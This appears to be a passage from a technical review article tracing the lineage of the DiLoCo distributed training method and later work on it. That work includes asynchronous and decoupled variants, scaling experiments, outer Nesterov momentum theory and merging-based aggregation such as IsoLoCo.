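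These results don't overturn the ImageNet study, because DiLoCo changed several things at once. It trained transformers on text instead of convolutional networks on images, with AdamW instead of SGD as the inner optimizer and Nesterov momentum instead of plain averaging for the outer update. Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task and one architecture, and note that convolutional networks are known to be more sensitive to averaging. Their experiments show that workers can train language models for long stretches without communicating, but they don't show which of the changes made this possible.

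### What the authors credit

Douillard and colleagues acknowledge most of the earlier work they built on. They call DiLoCo a variant of FedAvg and a particular case of FedOpt with a momentum-based outer optimizer. They say the outer optimizers in FedOpt and SlowMo inspired their use of Nesterov momentum.

They also say that much of their work drew on research into linear mode connectivity, which asks when one can average trained networks without ruining them. Take two networks with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and consider every mixture

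(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, for λ from 0 to 1.

The networks are linearly connected if the loss stays low all along this line, and separated by a loss barrier if it rises in between. Copies of one pretrained model often remain connected after fine-tuning on different tasks or with different settings, and averaging them can combine their strengths. McMahan's pairs of digit-recognition networks, which mixed well only if they had the same starting point, were an early example.

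DiLoCo's workers, like FedAvg's clients, start every round from a common model. Experiments, such as those with different values of H, are needed to find how long the workers can then train separately before a loss barrier appears between their models. Most researchers studying linear connectivity average models once, after training, whereas Douillard and colleagues average them repeatedly during training. They cite two similar earlier methods. Branch-Train-Merge averages models after each has fully trained on its own task, and PAPA averages up to ten models every few steps. Both are roughly equivalent to DiLoCo with a plain average as the outer step.

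The same research suggested to them that larger models interfere with each other less when averaged. In their tests, using eight workers instead of one improved perplexity by 4.33% at 60 million parameters, 7.45% at 150 million and 7.49% at 400 million. This is weak evidence for the idea, because the improvement barely grew from 150 million to 400 million parameters and they had tuned the settings only for the 150-million model.

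The paper mentions other works only for comparison, including Lookahead, FedMom, the ImageNet study and a 2020 report by Shawn Presser. Presser had already applied Local SGD to language models, but without an outer optimizer.

### Was Nesterov momentum outside the workers new?

Douillard and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, only FedMom had used Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer. This is wrong, because at least three other methods had:

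- Chen and Huo tested a Nesterov variant of BMUF in 2016. With constant settings, its broadcast model follows the same update rule as DiLoCo's shared model.
- Hsu and colleagues used Nesterov momentum on the server in their FedAvgM experiments in 2019.
- BMUF-Adam, from *Parallelizing Adam Optimizer with Blockwise Model-Update Filtering*, combined it with Adam inside the workers in 2020.

The DiLoCo paper cites none of the three, but it does credit Wang and colleagues' SlowMo paper, whose abstract names BMUF as the inspiration, and Reddi and colleagues' paper, which lists FedAvgM as an instance of FedOpt. DiLoCo therefore descends from BMUF through SlowMo, whether or not Douillard and colleagues knew the speech paper.

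Douillard and colleagues do hedge the statement, and they do not present outer Nesterov momentum as their invention. They distinguish DiLoCo from FedMom mainly by scale, reporting that FedMom's language experiment used a one-layer recurrent network, two workers and H = 20. They also note that FedMom's inner optimizer was SGD, whereas DiLoCo's is AdamW. DiLoCo and BMUF-Adam have nearly the same inner optimizer, but the algorithms still differ because DiLoCo does not average and correct m and v as BMUF-Adam does.

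The table sets DiLoCo beside FedAvg and the earlier methods with outer momentum.

| Method | Inner optimizer | Outer optimizer | H | Model | Workers | In DiLoCo's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (2016) | SGD | Plain average | One or more passes over a client's data | Small image and text networks | A random fraction of the clients | Credited |
| BMUF (2016) | SGD with momentum | Classical or Nesterov momentum | About 22.5 minutes of speech | Speech networks, 11 and 63 million parameters | 8–64 | Not cited |
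| FedAvgM (2019) | SGD | Nesterov momentum | About 8 or 40 | Small convolutional network | 5–40 per round, from 100 | Not cited |
| SlowMo (2019) | SGD with momentum, or Adam | Classical momentum | 12 for isolated workers | Image networks and a translation transformer | 8 or 32 servers | Credited |
| FedMom (2020) | SGD | Nesterov momentum | 20 | One-layer recurrent network | 2 | Compared |
| BMUF-Adam (2020) | Adam | Nesterov momentum | 8 in the first tests | Text- and speech-recognition networks | Up to 64 | Not cited |
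| DiLoCo (2023) | AdamW | Nesterov momentum | 500; tested 50–2,000 | Transformers, 60–400 million parameters | 8; tested up to 64 | |

DiLoCo's settings also look much like BMUF's. With eight workers, both used β = 0.9. BMUF's rule for choosing the settings uses the ratio α/(k(1 − β)). This is 1/(8 × 0.1) = 1.25 for BMUF and 0.7/(8 × 0.1) = 0.875 for DiLoCo, both fairly close to 1.

This doesn't show that Douillard and colleagues borrowed the rule, since 0.9 is a very common momentum and they chose it after trying 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. They used the same α and β in all their experiments, so with 64 workers the rule gives about 0.11. Chen and Huo raised β to 0.986 with 64 workers to keep the value slightly above 1. If their reasoning carries over to language models, DiLoCo's fixed momentum may be one reason it gained so little from 64 workers.

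By 2020, other researchers had used every major part of DiLoCo's design except its use of AdamW instead of Adam. DiLoCo's new result was how rarely workers could communicate while training a transformer language model. BMUF with eight workers made 3,100 exchanges over its five passes through the speech data, while DiLoCo made 128 and still matched synchronous training with the same compute and data. The tests without a synchronous start, with clustered data and with lost exchanges made it more plausible that the method would work across distant data centers. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the leading language models of the time.

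## Later tests of the inherited design (2024–2026)

DiLoCo inherited several design choices from federated averaging and its successors. The server waits for every worker to finish, takes a plain average of their updates, and applies it to the model using an outer optimizer with momentum. From 2024 on, researchers changed these choices one at a time and moved to larger models.

### Workers that do not wait

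Each round of DiLoCo lasts until the slowest worker finishes its H steps, so the faster workers sit idle. Two months after the DiLoCo paper, *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling* (Liu, Chhaparia et al., 2024) tested letting the server update the shared model whenever any worker finished. Six of DiLoCo's nine authors worked on the study.

"Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling" (2024) tested DiLoCo on a 20-million-parameter model with four workers of different speeds and H = 50, starting from a model already trained for 24,000 steps. AdamW as the inner optimizer and Nesterov momentum as the outer one was still the best combination tested. But asynchronous DiLoCo reached a perplexity of about 44.3, worse than the 41.35 of ordinary DiLoCo and the 42.47 of synchronous training with four times the batch size. The result was just as bad when all four workers were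 equally fast. With plain SGD as the outer optimizer, however, the asynchronous version beat the synchronous one, so the problem came from applying momentum to one update at a time.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with four workers that return the same pseudo-gradient P. Ordinary DiLoCo averages the four and takes one outer step. With β = 0.9, P moves the model by 1.9αP in that step, and 90% of the old momentum remains. Taking a separate outer step for each pseudo-gradient moves the model by about 12.1αP in total and leaves only 66% of the old momentum. A smaller α would reduce the movement, but the momentum would still decay too fast.

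Giving late updates less weight or discarding them barely helped. Collecting several updates before each outer step worked much better but made early training unstable. Liu and colleagues propose delayed Nesterov, which separates the gradient and momentum parts of the outer step. When a pseudo-gradient P arrives, the server immediately takes a small step without momentum, θ ← θ − αP/N, and stores P. After N arrivals, it updates the momentum u once, using the average of the stored values, and then applies the momentum part, θ ← θ − αβu. Together these moves equal one ordinary Nesterov step on the averaged pseudo-gradient.

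They combined this with a second change, in which slower workers take fewer inner steps so that all finish at about the same time. When worker speeds differed greatly, the combination reached a perplexity of 41.13, slightly better than DiLoCo, and took less time in their simulated schedule. It also roughly matched DiLoCo on models with 60 and 150 million parameters. With 16 workers, though, synchronous training with 16 times the batch size did better (40.60 compared with 40.98).

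### Larger models and a tuned baseline

In 2025, Zachary Charles, Zachary Garrett and Keith Rush, who had co-written the FedOpt paper, joined Douillard on papers about DiLoCo. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, workers exchange a few layers at a time instead of the whole model, compress the data to four bits per parameter, and continue training while it is being sent. The outer step is still Nesterov momentum on the averaged pseudo-gradient, applied separately to each group of layers.

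The same three researchers and Douillard also contributed to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. The team trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters from scratch, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 workers and H = 30. They searched over learning rates and batch sizes for each model size, then used the trends across sizes to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

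Their design removes two weaknesses of the 2023 experiments by tuning the synchronous baseline separately and by training each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, however many workers shared each batch. The table shows the final loss, where lower is better.

| Parameters | Synchronous | 1 worker | 2 workers | 4 workers | 8 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
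| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not tested |

With a fixed amount of data, adding workers almost always made the model worse, but the penalty shrank as models grew. With eight workers, it fell from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. Training with two workers beat synchronous training at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

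The trend is less certain beyond the sizes that Charles and colleagues tuned. Their separate power-law fits predicted a slightly lower loss for DiLoCo with four workers than for synchronous training at 10 billion parameters, but its measured loss was 0.29% higher. The fit for synchronous training gives a loss of about 2.02 at that size, compared with the measured 2.090. That error is more than ten times the differences between the methods, so the fits are too inaccurate to predict which method will have the lower loss at larger sizes.

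DiLoCo also tolerated larger batches than synchronous training, and the best batch size rose with the number of workers. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same data, so training can finish sooner even on a fast network. In further tests with H up to 300, H = 1, where the outer optimizer acts after every inner step, gave the worst results. Among values above 1, the loss rose with H, but less so for larger models.

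The best outer learning rate α hardly depended on model size, so researchers can tune it on small models. It rose with H and with the number of workers. Charles and colleagues found the rise with H surprising, since workers drift further apart when H is larger, which might seem to call for a smaller α. The rise with the number of workers fits Chen and Huo's rule for making up for averaging, except that Chen and Huo raised β, whereas Charles and colleagues kept β at 0.9 and raised α.

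### What the outer step contributes

As in 2023, the outer step improved training even with one worker. Single-worker DiLoCo had a lower loss than synchronous training at every model size in the table. *SNOO*, a study from Meta, isolates this effect by applying DiLoCo's outer Nesterov step to a single model, a method that is the same as Lookahead when momentum is removed.

On open-source models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters, AdamW alone would have needed 1.4 to 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same loss as AdamW with the outer step. In larger runs of up to 10²³ arithmetic operations, the ratio was mostly between 1.5 and 2.5. These ratios come from curves fitted to a few runs, so they are less direct evidence than a comparison of two training runs. In one such comparison, a 300-million-parameter model trained with the outer step needed 78% as many steps to reach the final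 loss of a model trained with AdamW alone.

*SNOO* suggests that the outer step may work partly as regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Models trained with the outer step had smaller weights and handled repeated data better. Two theoretical papers find that the step helps optimization itself.

**Outer learning rates above 1.** Khaled and colleagues, who include Manzil Zaheer, another FedOpt author, study convex losses, workers with identically distributed data and SGD as the inner optimizer. Without outer momentum, they bound the error after R rounds, up to a constant, by

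D²/(ηαRH) + ησ² max(α, 1)/k + Lη²σ²H

Here η is the inner learning rate, D the starting distance from the optimum, σ² the variance of the gradient noise, and L a limit on how fast the gradient changes. The first term is the distance still to cover, the second is noise that averaging reduces, and the third is drift between the workers.

Doubling α from 1 to 2 while halving the inner learning rate η leaves the first two terms unchanged but cuts the drift term to a quarter, because that term depends only on η. This is why an α above 1 can help. A large α can also compensate for an η that is too small, but not for one that is too large. However, with H = 500, the largest η the theorem allows at α = 2 is about 1/500 of the largest it allows at α = 1.

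Momentum lengthens the outer step, so DiLoCo's α of 0.7 need not contradict this result. Khaled and colleagues show that with classical momentum, α is replaced by α/(1 − β), which is 7 for DiLoCo's settings.

Khaled and colleagues also analyze Nesterov's accelerated method as the outer optimizer. Without gradient noise, the error bound then falls as 1/(R²H) instead of 1/(RH), so doubling the number of rounds cuts it to a quarter instead of half, while doubling H still halves it. The drift terms also shrink faster as rounds are added, but acceleration does not improve the sampling-noise term, which remains of order 1/√(kRH).

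The theorem uses a momentum schedule that changes during training, while DiLoCo keeps β constant and uses AdamW as its inner optimizer. In experiments with AdamW on language models of up to 1 billion parameters, outer Nesterov momentum consistently beat plain averaging. These results support using outer Nesterov momentum in practice, although the proof doesn't cover the experiments.

*High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (Agarwala, 2026) analyzes linear regression with very many parameters and data points, using SGD without momentum as both the inner and outer optimizer. Under mild technical conditions, one worker with an outer learning rate α above 1 and a smaller inner learning rate eventually converges faster than SGD with its best constant learning rate. Lookahead's recommended α was below 1, so this advantage doesn't come from that setting.

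In this model, several workers do worse than one if the total batch size stays fixed. Agarwala proves this for data that varies about equally in all directions. Each worker has a smaller batch, and the extra noise from early steps in a round affects the later ones before averaging can remove it. The suggested remedy is to divide the inner learning rate by √k and multiply α by √k, where k is the number of workers. With four workers, this halves the inner learning rate and doubles α.

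The larger α agrees with what Charles and colleagues found in language models. But their best inner learning rate and best total batch size both rose with the number of workers, so the experiment isn't a clean test of the rule.

Agarwala also studies momentum at both levels, but only without gradient noise. In that setting, outer Nesterov momentum speeds up training more than classical momentum does. The analysis doesn't include AdamW's separate scaling of each parameter.

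**Stability with long rounds.** In Agarwala's model, averaging over more workers may not keep training stable when H is large, even without outer momentum. Suppose the inner learning rate is slightly too high, so that noise increases a worker's expected squared error by 1% per step. After a round of 500 steps, the error is about 145 times as large. Averaging eight workers removes at most seven-eighths of it, so the shared model's error still grows at least 18-fold. The number of workers needed to prevent this growth rises exponentially with H.

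### Training through hardware failures

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) returned to the problem of workers having to wait, mainly to keep training going when chips fail. As in Streaming DiLoCo, workers exchange one part of the model at a time. They continue training while a central program collects the parts, applies the outer Nesterov step and sends back the result.

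The program can proceed as soon as one worker has reported, but it waits for others when it has spare time. It gives more weight to workers that have processed more tokens since the last exchange. A failed worker gets a weight of zero and can later copy a current model from another worker.

The short wait was essential. In a test on two kinds of chip, eight workers trained a model with 2 billion parameters. The scores are averages over several benchmarks, and useful time is the share of allocated time the chips spent on training steps.

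| Rule for the outer step | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight workers | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed after one worker | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed after one, but use spare time to wait | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the extra wait, the program usually received one worker's update at a time, much as in the asynchronous training that had gone wrong in 2024. Grouping the updates restored the model's quality without leaving chips idle.

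Decoupled DiLoCo also reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight workers, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training. Synchronous training spent 58%, even though it could drop failed groups of chips and continue. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models had nearly the same average scores, 69.8 and 69.7 on text and 58.6 and 59.4 on vision. Simulated failures may miss problems that occur in a real system of that size.

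Decoupled DiLoCo has an unusually direct connection to federated learning. Charles and Rush helped lead the project, Garrett was a core contributor, and Brendan McMahan, the first author of the FedAvg paper, is listed among the advisers and sponsors. Decoupled DiLoCo credits Hsu's and Reddi's papers with first proposing separate inner and outer optimizers. This credits Hsu, whom the 2023 paper omitted, but still overlooks BMUF, which had used both optimizers in 2016.

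### Replacing the plain average

In the 2023 experiments with clustered data, the plain average of the workers' changes shrank roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of workers. To avoid this, Decoupled DiLoCo averages the changes' lengths and directions separately, then scales the average direction to length 1 and multiplies it by the average length.

For 16 changes at exact right angles, the new rule makes the combined change four times as long as the plain average. In tests with 16 workers, using the rule for everything except the word embeddings raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. The gains were smaller with eight workers. In the ideal case, where the changes have equal lengths and are at right angles, the rule is equivalent to multiplying α by √k, so some of the improvement may come from a longer outer step.

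In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) change the direction of the average as well. They start from model merging, which combines several fine-tuned copies of one model. A common method, task arithmetic, subtracts the original parameters from each copy, sums the differences, and adds the scaled sum to the original. DiLoCo with plain SGD as its outer optimizer does the same thing once per round, so methods that reduce conflicts between merged models might also help DiLoCo.

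Iso-C worked best of the five merging methods tested. It factors the averaged change to each weight matrix into UΣVᵀ, a combination of independent directions whose strengths, called singular values, are in Σ. It replaces each singular value with the mean of them all, so that a few strong directions no longer dominate the update. IsoLoCo then adds outer Nesterov momentum.

The main comparison used a model with 178 million parameters, with AdamW as the inner optimizer and 30 local steps between synchronizations (H = 30). The total batch size and the amount of data stayed fixed as the number of workers grew. Synchronous training reached a loss of 2.881.

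| Workers | SGD outside, plain average | DiLoCo | Iso-C without momentum | IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.887 | 2.869 | 2.855 | 2.842 |
| 8 | 2.990 | 2.950 | 2.929 | 2.889 |
| 32 | 3.178 | 3.077 | 3.070 | 2.992 |
| 128 | 3.601 | 3.355 | 3.280 | 3.160 |

Iso-C beat DiLoCo at every worker count without using momentum, and IsoLoCo's lead over DiLoCo grew from 0.027 with one worker to 0.195 with 128. Adding momentum still improved Iso-C in every case. The test with 128 workers is extreme because each worker's batch held only two sequences of text.

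IsoLoCo also reached lower losses than DiLoCo on larger models. At 512 million parameters, its loss was 2.610 with eight workers and 2.716 with 64, compared with DiLoCo's 2.675 and 2.863. At 1 billion parameters and eight workers, IsoLoCo's loss was 2.421 and DiLoCo's was 2.450.

IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo shrank when workers communicated less often. With eight workers and 178 million parameters, it fell from 0.061 at H = 30 to 0.017 at H = 240, where IsoLoCo reached 2.991 and DiLoCo 3.008. Horoi and colleagues didn't test H = 500, DiLoCo's original setting, but the trend suggests IsoLoCo may offer little there.

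Most of the gain came from weakening the strongest directions. Weakening only the directions with above-average strength gave a loss of 2.894, almost as good as the full method's 2.889, while strengthening only the weak ones gave 2.931. MuLoCo, a 2025 variant of DiLoCo, applies a similar idea to every inner step by replacing AdamW with the Muon optimizer. Combining MuLoCo with IsoLoCo gave the lowest losses with 32 or more workers.

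The Decoupled DiLoCo team had also tried Iso-C but found it worse than plain averaging. It suggests that merging methods suit models that have trained separately for a long time on different data, whereas its own system merges part of the model at almost every step. But each part trained for 24 steps between exchanges, close to the 30 steps in Horoi's main tests, so the interval alone is unlikely to explain the different results. Tuning may matter more, because replacing the strengths with their mean generally shortens the update, and Horoi and colleagues had to extend their search to outer learning rates above 2.
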